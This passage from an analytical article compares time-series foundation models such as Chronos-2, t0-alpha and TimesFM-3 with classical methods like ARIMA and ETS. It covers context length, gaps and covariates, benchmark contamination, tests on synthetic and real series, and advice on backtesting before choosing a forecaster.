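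A shorter context sometimes gave better forecasts. On daily COVID-19 deaths, t0-alpha's forecasts were 22% better from the last 64 values than from all 182. The first months of the pandemic followed a different pattern, and the model apparently didn't discount them. Forecasts on three server datasets also improved with a shorter context, by 1 to 2%. Dropping the data from before a known break is worth trying, and a quick test on past data will show whether it helps.

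On the Victorian demand series, models differ in how much they gain from the same history. The table gives their average error, in megawatts, for one-day forecasts in late 2024.

| Model | Three weeks of context | Eleven months of context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 349 | 324 | −7% |
| t0-beta | 369 | 335 | −9% |
| t0-alpha | 380 | 373 | −2% |
| TS-ICL | 358 | 365 | +2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 457 | 433 | −5% |
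| TimesFM-2.5 | 477 | 454 | −5% |

Three weeks of October weather contain few hot days, while eleven months include the previous summer. The first four models also receive the temperature, so they could in principle learn from the longer context how demand responds to heat, but only two of them gained much from it. The longer context also made Chronos-2 about ten times slower.

Fine-tuning can replace some of the context, because the model stores in its weights some of what it would otherwise have to get from the context each time. Dai and colleagues tested TimesFM-2.5 on 23 datasets with either 96 or 512 steps of history. Without fine-tuning, its MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 1.04 with the short context, worse than repeating the last season, and 0.80 with the long one. After fine-tuning on each dataset, the figures were 0.83 and 0.75.

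### Gaps in the history

Meters fail, leaving gaps in the context. Meyer and colleagues deleted part of the context in the same 12 tasks, either scattered single values or continuous blocks that imitate an outage. The table gives each model's CRPS on the incomplete context divided by its CRPS on the complete context.

| Deleted | Model | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered values | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
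| | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |

Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than outages did for every model, although Meyer and colleagues had expected the opposite. Scattered gaps probably do more harm because they affect more patches. If 10% of values go missing at random, only about 3% of 32-step patches stay complete, while an outage of the same total length leaves most patches complete. Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy, partly because it forecast the series in a dataset together and could use one series to fill gaps in another.

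The COVID-19 data also had the worst result here. With three quarters of the values deleted at random, t0-alpha's error was 6.5 times as large, TiRex's 5.7 times and Chronos-2's 4.4 times. About 45 scattered values remained, not many fewer than the 64 consecutive ones that had given more accurate forecasts than the full history. For such a short series, having the latest values in unbroken sequence evidently matters more than how many values remain.

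The three models receive a marker for each missing value, but some sensors skip a reading and the series continues with no sign of a gap. To prepare HART for this, Lin and colleagues deleted random points, without marking them, from 13 million of its 43 million synthetic training sequences.

### What covariates add

Meyer and colleagues measured the value of covariates by running t0-alpha with and without them on every fev-bench task that includes covariates, changing nothing else.

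| Covariates | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known over the horizon | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 19 |
| Known only up to the origin | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 9 |

The rise in skill from 36.7 to 43.0 means that the average loss fell by about 10%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.2 to 10.9 points, so skill clearly rose, but by an uncertain amount. Two of the 30 tasks account for roughly two fifths of the average improvement. On German day-ahead electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar power cut the loss by 51%. On daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain, information about planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%.

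The covariate results are also some of the best evidence that synthetic training data helps. None of t0-alpha's real training series had covariates with known future values, so it learned to use them entirely from synthetic series built on causal graphs and other invented relationships. This ability carried over to real price and shop data.

To check that the model was using the covariates hour by hour, Meyer and colleagues shifted the German demand and renewables forecasts in time. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the loss. Shuffling the hours was still better than leaving the covariates out, which they attribute to the values still containing information about the overall level.

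Known future covariates made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks. The largest deterioration was 15%, on an electricity series recorded every 15 minutes and supplied with weather data. On the M5 retail data, eight covariates, including prices and calendar events, changed the loss by less than 2% at weekly and monthly resolution. t0-alpha's synthetic training data included decoy covariates unrelated to the target, but this evidently did not train the model well enough to ignore useless inputs. Because the model needs no retraining, a user can test it on past data with and without covariates and keep them only where they help.

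## Benchmarks, classical methods and simple tests

On public leaderboards, the best pretrained forecasters beat the seasonal naive forecast by about a third on MASE and by more than half on CRPS. These results aren't enough to decide whether to replace ARIMA or exponential smoothing, because seasonal naive is a weak baseline and many of the test series are old enough to be in some model's training data. Direct comparisons with classical methods and tests on artificial series where the right forecast is known provide better evidence.

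### Four benchmarks and the standings in October 2026

Model builders mostly quote four public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval, which Red Hat Research Quarterly calls the field's de facto leaderboard, has 97 tasks from seven domains. Each task is one dataset at one sampling frequency and one range of horizons. Salesforce counts over 144,000 series and 177 million values in the benchmark. fev-bench has 100 tasks, some with covariates, and TIME, which appeared in 2026, has 98. Datadog's BOOM covers only server metrics.

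The table gives some of the scores that *Timestral* lists for 15 October 2026, but none for BOOM. Lower is better for GIFT-Eval and TIME, whose scores are errors relative to seasonal naive, and higher is better for the fev-bench skill score.

| Model | Attention over time | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | TIME, CRPS | fev-bench, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million | causal | 0.658 | 0.446 | 0.522 | 50.4 |
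| t0-gamma | causal | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.534 | 49.4 |
| TimesFM-3 | causal | 0.667 | 0.456 | 0.536 | 49.0 |
| Falcon-2.0 | both directions | 0.666 | 0.486 | – | – |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion | causal | 0.696 | 0.476 | 0.539 | 44.4 |
| Chronos-2 | both directions | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 47.3 |
| Moirai 2.0 | causal | 0.728 | 0.516 | 0.589 | 39.3 |

The top three models are causal, but encoders score nearly as well. Falcon-2.0 has a slightly lower MASE on GIFT-Eval than TimesFM-3, though its CRPS is 7% higher. Chronos-2, a year older than Timestral, still beats the largest Toto 2.0 on fev-bench, where covariates help. The distinction between encoders and decoders has also become less clear. Mistral calls Timestral a causal encoder because it has separate prediction tokens, although it processes context tokens just as a decoder does.

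The gaps at the top of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard are small. Timestral's CRPS is 2% below that of TimesFM-3, while the two versions of TiRex-2, labelled "pretrained" and "zero-shot", differ by 2.4%. Other results do support Timestral's lead. It had the lower error on most tasks against every rival that Mistral compared it with. In Mistral's own tests on IND-Eval, a benchmark of 187 industrial tasks, Timestral's error was about 7% below that of t0-gamma.

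fev-bench may also say less about covariates than its design suggests. Meyer and colleagues, who built t0, point out that models which read only the target series, such as TiRex, still rank near the top. Either accuracy on the target itself matters most, or the benchmark does not isolate skill with covariates very well.

### What an average hides

A leaderboard score depends on which series go into the average. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight groups by their structure. In every set of tasks, TimesFM-3 came first in at least five of the eight groups, but not in all of them. On GIFT-Eval's medium horizons, its error in one group was 17% higher than Chronos-2's. A user whose series mostly belong to that group would do better with Chronos-2.

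Roque and colleagues found that 46% of the models they compared would each have appeared to be the best if tested on just four datasets chosen to suit it. The choice of datasets may therefore explain why benchmarks disagreed about foundation models as a class. The summary of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models*, lists one benchmark with results in their favor, one where statistical models beat deep learning on single series, and one where foundation models matched but did not beat networks trained for each dataset.

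*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, March 2026) more sharply criticizes the nine datasets that most papers on long-horizon forecasting use. These cover electrical transformer temperatures, electricity, traffic, weather, exchange rates and influenza. Most have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue unchanged from the training period into the test period. SparseTSF, a model with fewer than a thousand parameters, matches or beats much larger networks by handling the repeating part of the series separately, so that it only has to learn the slow movement around it. One-layer linear models had already beaten the transformer networks of 2022 on all nine datasets.

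Saqur and colleagues want benchmarks to include more series with breaks and changing volatility, and they want every paper on a neural forecaster to report classical baselines suited to the data. Their criticism applies more to those nine datasets than to GIFT-Eval, which mixes many more kinds of series. But it affects much of the evidence about feedback, because Nguyen, Ma, Li and their colleagues all compared rollouts with direct forecasts on datasets from this group. A stable cycle makes a series easier to forecast by rollout, because the model can keep repeating the cycle.

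Saqur and colleagues also object to averaging across very different tasks. They imagine ranking athletes by combined results in running, cricket, soccer and chess, where a consistent amateur could finish ahead of the world's best sprinter. The objection is fair for someone with one kind of series, but a company with thousands of different series and nobody to choose a method for each needs one that is consistent across them, even if it isn't the best on any.

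### Test data in the training corpus

A model can also score well because it was trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 foundation models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these had not been used to train any of the models, so the rest can't support a fair comparison of all 22.

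Overlaps between pretraining and test data are hard to spot because datasets circulate under several names. One set of household and business electricity readings appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. A set of Australian electricity demand series was part of the pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer but an unseen test set for Chronos and TimesFM.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues use an experiment from the GIFT-Eval paper to estimate how much leaked test data improves a model's score. The experiment compared two versions of Moirai, one trained on a clean corpus and an older one whose training corpus overlapped with about 0.1% of the test data. On the affected datasets, the older version's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The largest model gained the most from the leak,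 as one would expect if the models memorized the data.

The direction of the effect is believable, but the reported sizes are unreliable. At long horizons the average error was about 125% for the clean version and 96% for the leaky one, so both forecast badly. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data. The published table seems to contain a copying error, since the short- and medium-horizon figures for one dataset repeat the medium- and long-horizon figures for another.

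The Victorian demand test shows how hard it is to measure the effect of test data leaking into training. The 2014 readings in its older version are in a common training corpus, so a good score on them may come partly from memory. A rerun on late 2024 makes this much less likely, but comparing the two scores doesn't measure the leak's effect, because 2024 was harder to forecast. The seasonal naive error was 615 megawatts, against 331 in 2014, so a model whose error rose from 200 to 372 megawatts would have kept about the same percentage lead over seasonal naive. Even if the lead shrank, the cause could be the weather or changes in how Victorians use power. Measuring the leak's effect would require training two copies of one network, one with the 2014 readings and one without, and testing both on the same weeks.

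Information can also leak through related series from the same period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, including seven national stock indices but not the American S&P 500. For one version, the indices ended in December 2019. For the other, they continued through 2020 and included the pandemic crash. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500 for 2020. Until 1 May, the version trained on the other countries' crash had an average error of 190 points, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that, the two were about equally accurate. The 12% gain is only a rough figure because the runs varied a lot and the researchers tuned each network separately.

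To ensure that no model saw the test data in training, the data must come from after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. Few benchmarks meet this condition, and the required date moves later as new models are trained on more recent data.

### Nine processes with known rules

Two statisticians at Alexandria University avoided the problem in *Foundation or Formula* by generating new series. They used nine processes, whose rules they knew:

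| Process | Typical series | Classical family with the right form |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | fluctuates around a fixed average | ARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | the same, with a moving-average term | ARIMA |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | wanders upward | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | yearly cycle whose shape slowly changes | ARIMA |
| Exponential smoothing | slowly changing level, trend and yearly cycle | ETS |
| Level with a break | one large jump within the history | neither |
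| Logistic growth | S-shaped rise that levels off | neither |
| Intermittent demand | zero in about 70% of periods | neither |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | calm and turbulent spells | ARIMA, for the average only |

For each process, the statisticians generated 200 series at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the design and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts, and none of the hypotheses held without qualification.

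The baselines for TimesFM-3 were seasonal naive, automatically selected ARIMA and ETS models, Theta (a simple method that did well in earlier forecasting competitions), and the average of the ARIMA, ETS and Theta forecasts. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, 12, while TimesFM-3 received only the values.

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 scenarios, and one of the classical methods did in the other 20. Compared with automatic ARIMA alone, it was significantly better in 11 scenarios and worse in 9. The methods differed more strikingly in their worst cases. The table shows each method's MASE divided by that of the best method in the same scenario. The last column leaves out the two scenarios in which a seasonal series had only 24 values (two yearly cycles).

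| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst with more than two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

With two yearly cycles of history, the ARIMA and ETS software almost never selected a seasonal model, so its forecasts left out the yearly pattern. On data from an exponential smoothing process, automatic ETS had 2.7 times the error of seasonal naive. Its candidates included the true model, but the history was too short to estimate the seasonal part. TimesFM-3 doesn't fit parameters to a new series, but infers what it can from the context.

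With four or more cycles, the result reversed. Automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA series and 4 to 12% lower on the exponential smoothing series. Even seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA data at every length, because when a cycle changes slowly, each repetition is usually closest to the one before it. Adding covariates for the month of the year made TimesFM-3's forecasts worse in seven of eight scenarios.

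Among the foundation models tested, only TimesFM-3 had a small worst-case ratio. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, compared with 2.22 for automatic ARIMA. The worst ratio also depends on the competing methods. When the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being given the period, it was 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA's forecasts had not improved. Its ratio fell because seasonal naive, without the period, was easier to beat on short series, which made the best score used for comparison worse.

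The results otherwise held when the processes were changed. With random parameters, heavy-tailed noise or outliers, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the best classical method's was between 2.09 and 2.32. TimesFM-3 was trained partly on synthetic series, so some of the processes may resemble its training data, although none of these particular series can be in it.

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but a forecast of zero for every period scored better still. Forecasting the median minimizes expected MASE, and the median of a series that is mostly zeros is zero. A forecast of all zeros is useless for deciding when to restock. The quantiles of the past values also gave slightly better probabilistic forecasts than TimesFM-3.

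### A plateau that the models forecast to fall

The statisticians then regenerated the nine processes with a horizon of 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding the logistic series, automatic ARIMA had a smaller worst ratio than TimesFM-3 (1.41 against 1.80), but TimesFM-3 was still slightly better in the median scenario.

The logistic series went much worse. With 200 steps of history, these series had already leveled off near 200 when the forecast began, and the true process stays there. All three foundation models that the statisticians ran at this horizon forecast a decline:

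| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| Automatic ARIMA | – | 2.51 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1.11 |

This forecast drift doesn't come from error accumulation, since TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 predict all 48 steps in one pass. The study can't show what causes it. The models may have learned to predict a fall because many series in their training data rose steeply, flattened and then fell, as public interest in a news story does, but nobody has tested this. A user can catch such a forecast by comparing it with the recent level of the series.

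### Monthly business data and the economy after 2024

The statisticians also tested the methods on real data, starting with 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. Each series had at least 120 months of history. The M4 score averages two kinds of error, each divided by that of a simple seasonally adjusted forecast. In the second test, the methods forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data ends before this period, so the model can't have memorized these months. Lower is better in both columns.

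| Method | M4 score | US economic series, MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in the M4 competition | 0.831 | – |
| TiRex | 0.855 | 0.556 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 0.607 |
| Average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta | 0.868 | 0.556 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 0.540 |

Four of the original M4 entries beat every foundation model on this sample. FFORMA, the best of the four, averages classical forecasts using weights that depend on the features of each series. TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had ranked fifth to seventh. It is unclear whether the foundation models were trained on M4 data, which would make their scores look too good.

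TimesFM-3's advantage on short histories also appeared in real data. When the statisticians cut the M4 histories to the last 24 months, the average MASE was 1.03 for TiRex, 1.05 for TimesFM-3, 1.10 for the average of the three classical methods and 1.18 for automatic ARIMA. With 48 months, the average of the classical methods had caught up.

On the economic series, TimesFM-3 was significantly better only than seasonal naive. A few series raised its average error because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its median error was close to ARIMA's. All 101 forecasts start from the same month, so an unusual year and a half affects them all, and the small differences in the table may not hold for another period.

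### Series that should be easy

Averages over thousands of complicated series hide some failures. To find them, *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues at Layer 6 AI, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 simple artificial processes that includes straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves, pure noise and random walks. Each forecast covers 48 steps from a context of 208. The tests covered Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, but not the newest models.

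Chronos-2 forecast straight lines and fixed cycles well. Its error was about 1% of the error from repeating the historical average on linear trends, and about 3% on sawtooth waves. Its forecasts of exponential growth rose too slowly, and the true series moved 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecast did. On waves whose frequency keeps changing, Chronos-2 did slightly worse than a flat line at the average.

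Ghoroghchian and colleagues conclude that all three models are biased towards the historical mean. They counted how often a forecast fell on the mean's side of the outcome, which should happen half the time. On trends and cycles, it happened 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai. However, the count doesn't measure the size of the miss. On straight lines, Chronos-2's forecasts were almost perfect, yet they fell on the mean's side about 98% of the time. The exponential series are better evidence of the bias because the misses there were large.

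The most important test measured whether Chronos-2 can use a leading indicator. Each target came with a covariate that was an exact copy of it, running 48 steps ahead, so the covariate's last 48 values were the correct forecast. Copying them would have given an error of zero, but on random walks the covariate lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. In a separate check, Chronos-2 did copy a covariate when it received the values for the future steps themselves, but it failed here to carry past values of one series forward to later steps of another. Its layers pass information between series only at the same position in time, so a value from 48 steps back can reach the other series' forecast only indirectly.

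Moirai and Toto forecast far worse when given any second series, and their errors on random walks more than quadrupled. A fault in the test probably caused this. On a series of random steps, their errors were identical to two decimals in both covariate settings, which is very unlikely for models with different designs. The errors rose on series with different levels and stayed the same on noise around zero, as they would if the program had scored the forecast of the wrong series.

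Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 on the simple series to see which weaknesses training could remove:

| Fine-tuned on | Result |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth only | error more than halved |
| All trends | exponential forecasts improved, and the other trends stayed accurate |
| Noise and random series with a leading covariate | median error relative to the historical mean fell from 0.94 to 0.72 |
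| All 28 processes in all settings | errors relative to the simple baselines fell by only 1 to 2% |

The first result shows that rescaling the input doesn't make exponential growth impossible to forecast. In the third, the model learned to use the covariate to some extent. Its error of 0.72 is far from the zero that copying would give, but the loss was still falling when training stopped. Ghoroghchian and colleagues infer from the fourth that the architecture can't hold all these skills at once, but one training recipe isn't enough evidence for that. A network with 120 million parameters has room for 28 simple rules, and it might have learned them with a different mix of examples or a different learning rate.

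Leading indicators also exist in real data. On the Delaware River, a rise in flow at Montague reaches Trenton, about 100 miles downstream, roughly 14 hours later. The researchers forecast the Trenton flow 14 hours ahead with and without the Montague readings, using Chronos-2 and DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters fitted to these data. They repeated the test on Nvidia's share price, adding an artificial covariate that revealed the price 16 days early. The table gives the MASE.

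| Series | Model | Without the covariate | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Nvidia share price | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |

Without the covariate, Chronos-2 did better than the linear model on both series. With it, the linear model matched Chronos-2 on the river series and did much better on the share price. The river result is more useful because share prices aren't known 16 days in advance.

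### Returns on index futures

Financial returns are a different kind of test because they contain almost nothing to forecast. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on stock-index futures at intervals of minutes within the trading day. To check whether apparent skill was real, the researchers added placebo windows containing only noise, and series with a planted signal that persisted 80% of the time.

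The models forecast moves 0.92 to 1.14 times as large on the placebo windows as on real data, with the same error, so a trader could not have told from the forecasts whether the data came from a market or was noise. The models recovered the planted signal only partly at 5 minutes, and less well at 30 minutes.

Some common measures made the models look skilled anyway. A forecast of no change had the highest correlation with later price levels, because prices barely move in a few minutes. The models beat a standard regression at forecasting the volatility of returns, but only matched an exponentially weighted average that was already part of their input. The experiment covers a single market at short intervals and no fine-tuned models, but its checks would work for any forecaster. If a model does as well on shuffled or invented data as on the real series, its score doesn't come from skill.

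### When a classical method is the better choice

For one or a few important series with at least four complete seasonal cycles and an analyst to check the fit, automatic ARIMA is usually the better starting point. It was clearly more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the artificial seasonal series and about as accurate on real monthly data. An analyst can also inspect its few coefficients and explain them to an auditor, whereas a network with 331 million parameters gives the analyst nothing comparable to inspect when a forecast is bad. When the series follows a linear rule, a transformer cannot, in theory, beat the best linear predictor.

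When an analyst knows something that a decoder-only model can't easily infer, a small fitted model can make better use of it. For example, a regression on the upstream reading for the Delaware needs little more than the 14-hour lag. For products that rarely sell, the quantiles of past demand are hard to improve on. For asset returns over minutes, the right forecast is close to no change.

A foundation model is the safer choice for many varied series with short histories, where nobody has time to check each fit. Running time also matters with so many series. In *Foundation or Formula*, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per seasonal series of 96 steps on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. For a million such series, that is 27 days on one core against 7 hours on one card. Automatic ETS needed 107 milliseconds per series, or 30 hours in total,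 so classical forecasting at this scale doesn't need much hardware if it leaves out ARIMA.

A model's license can rule it out regardless of its accuracy. Google released the weights of TimesFM-3 for non-commercial use only, so a shop can't use them to plan its stock without a separate license. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 don't have this restriction, but both had larger worst-case errors than TimesFM-3 on the artificial series.

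Benchmark rankings can suggest which models to try, but a backtest on the user's own data is a better guide to which one to use. The backtest should forecast from several past dates, because one unusual period can determine the result of a single test, as the interest-rate cuts did for TimesFM-3. Where possible, all of these dates should be later than the model's training data. The backtest should also include a seasonal naive forecast and an automatic classical method for comparison.
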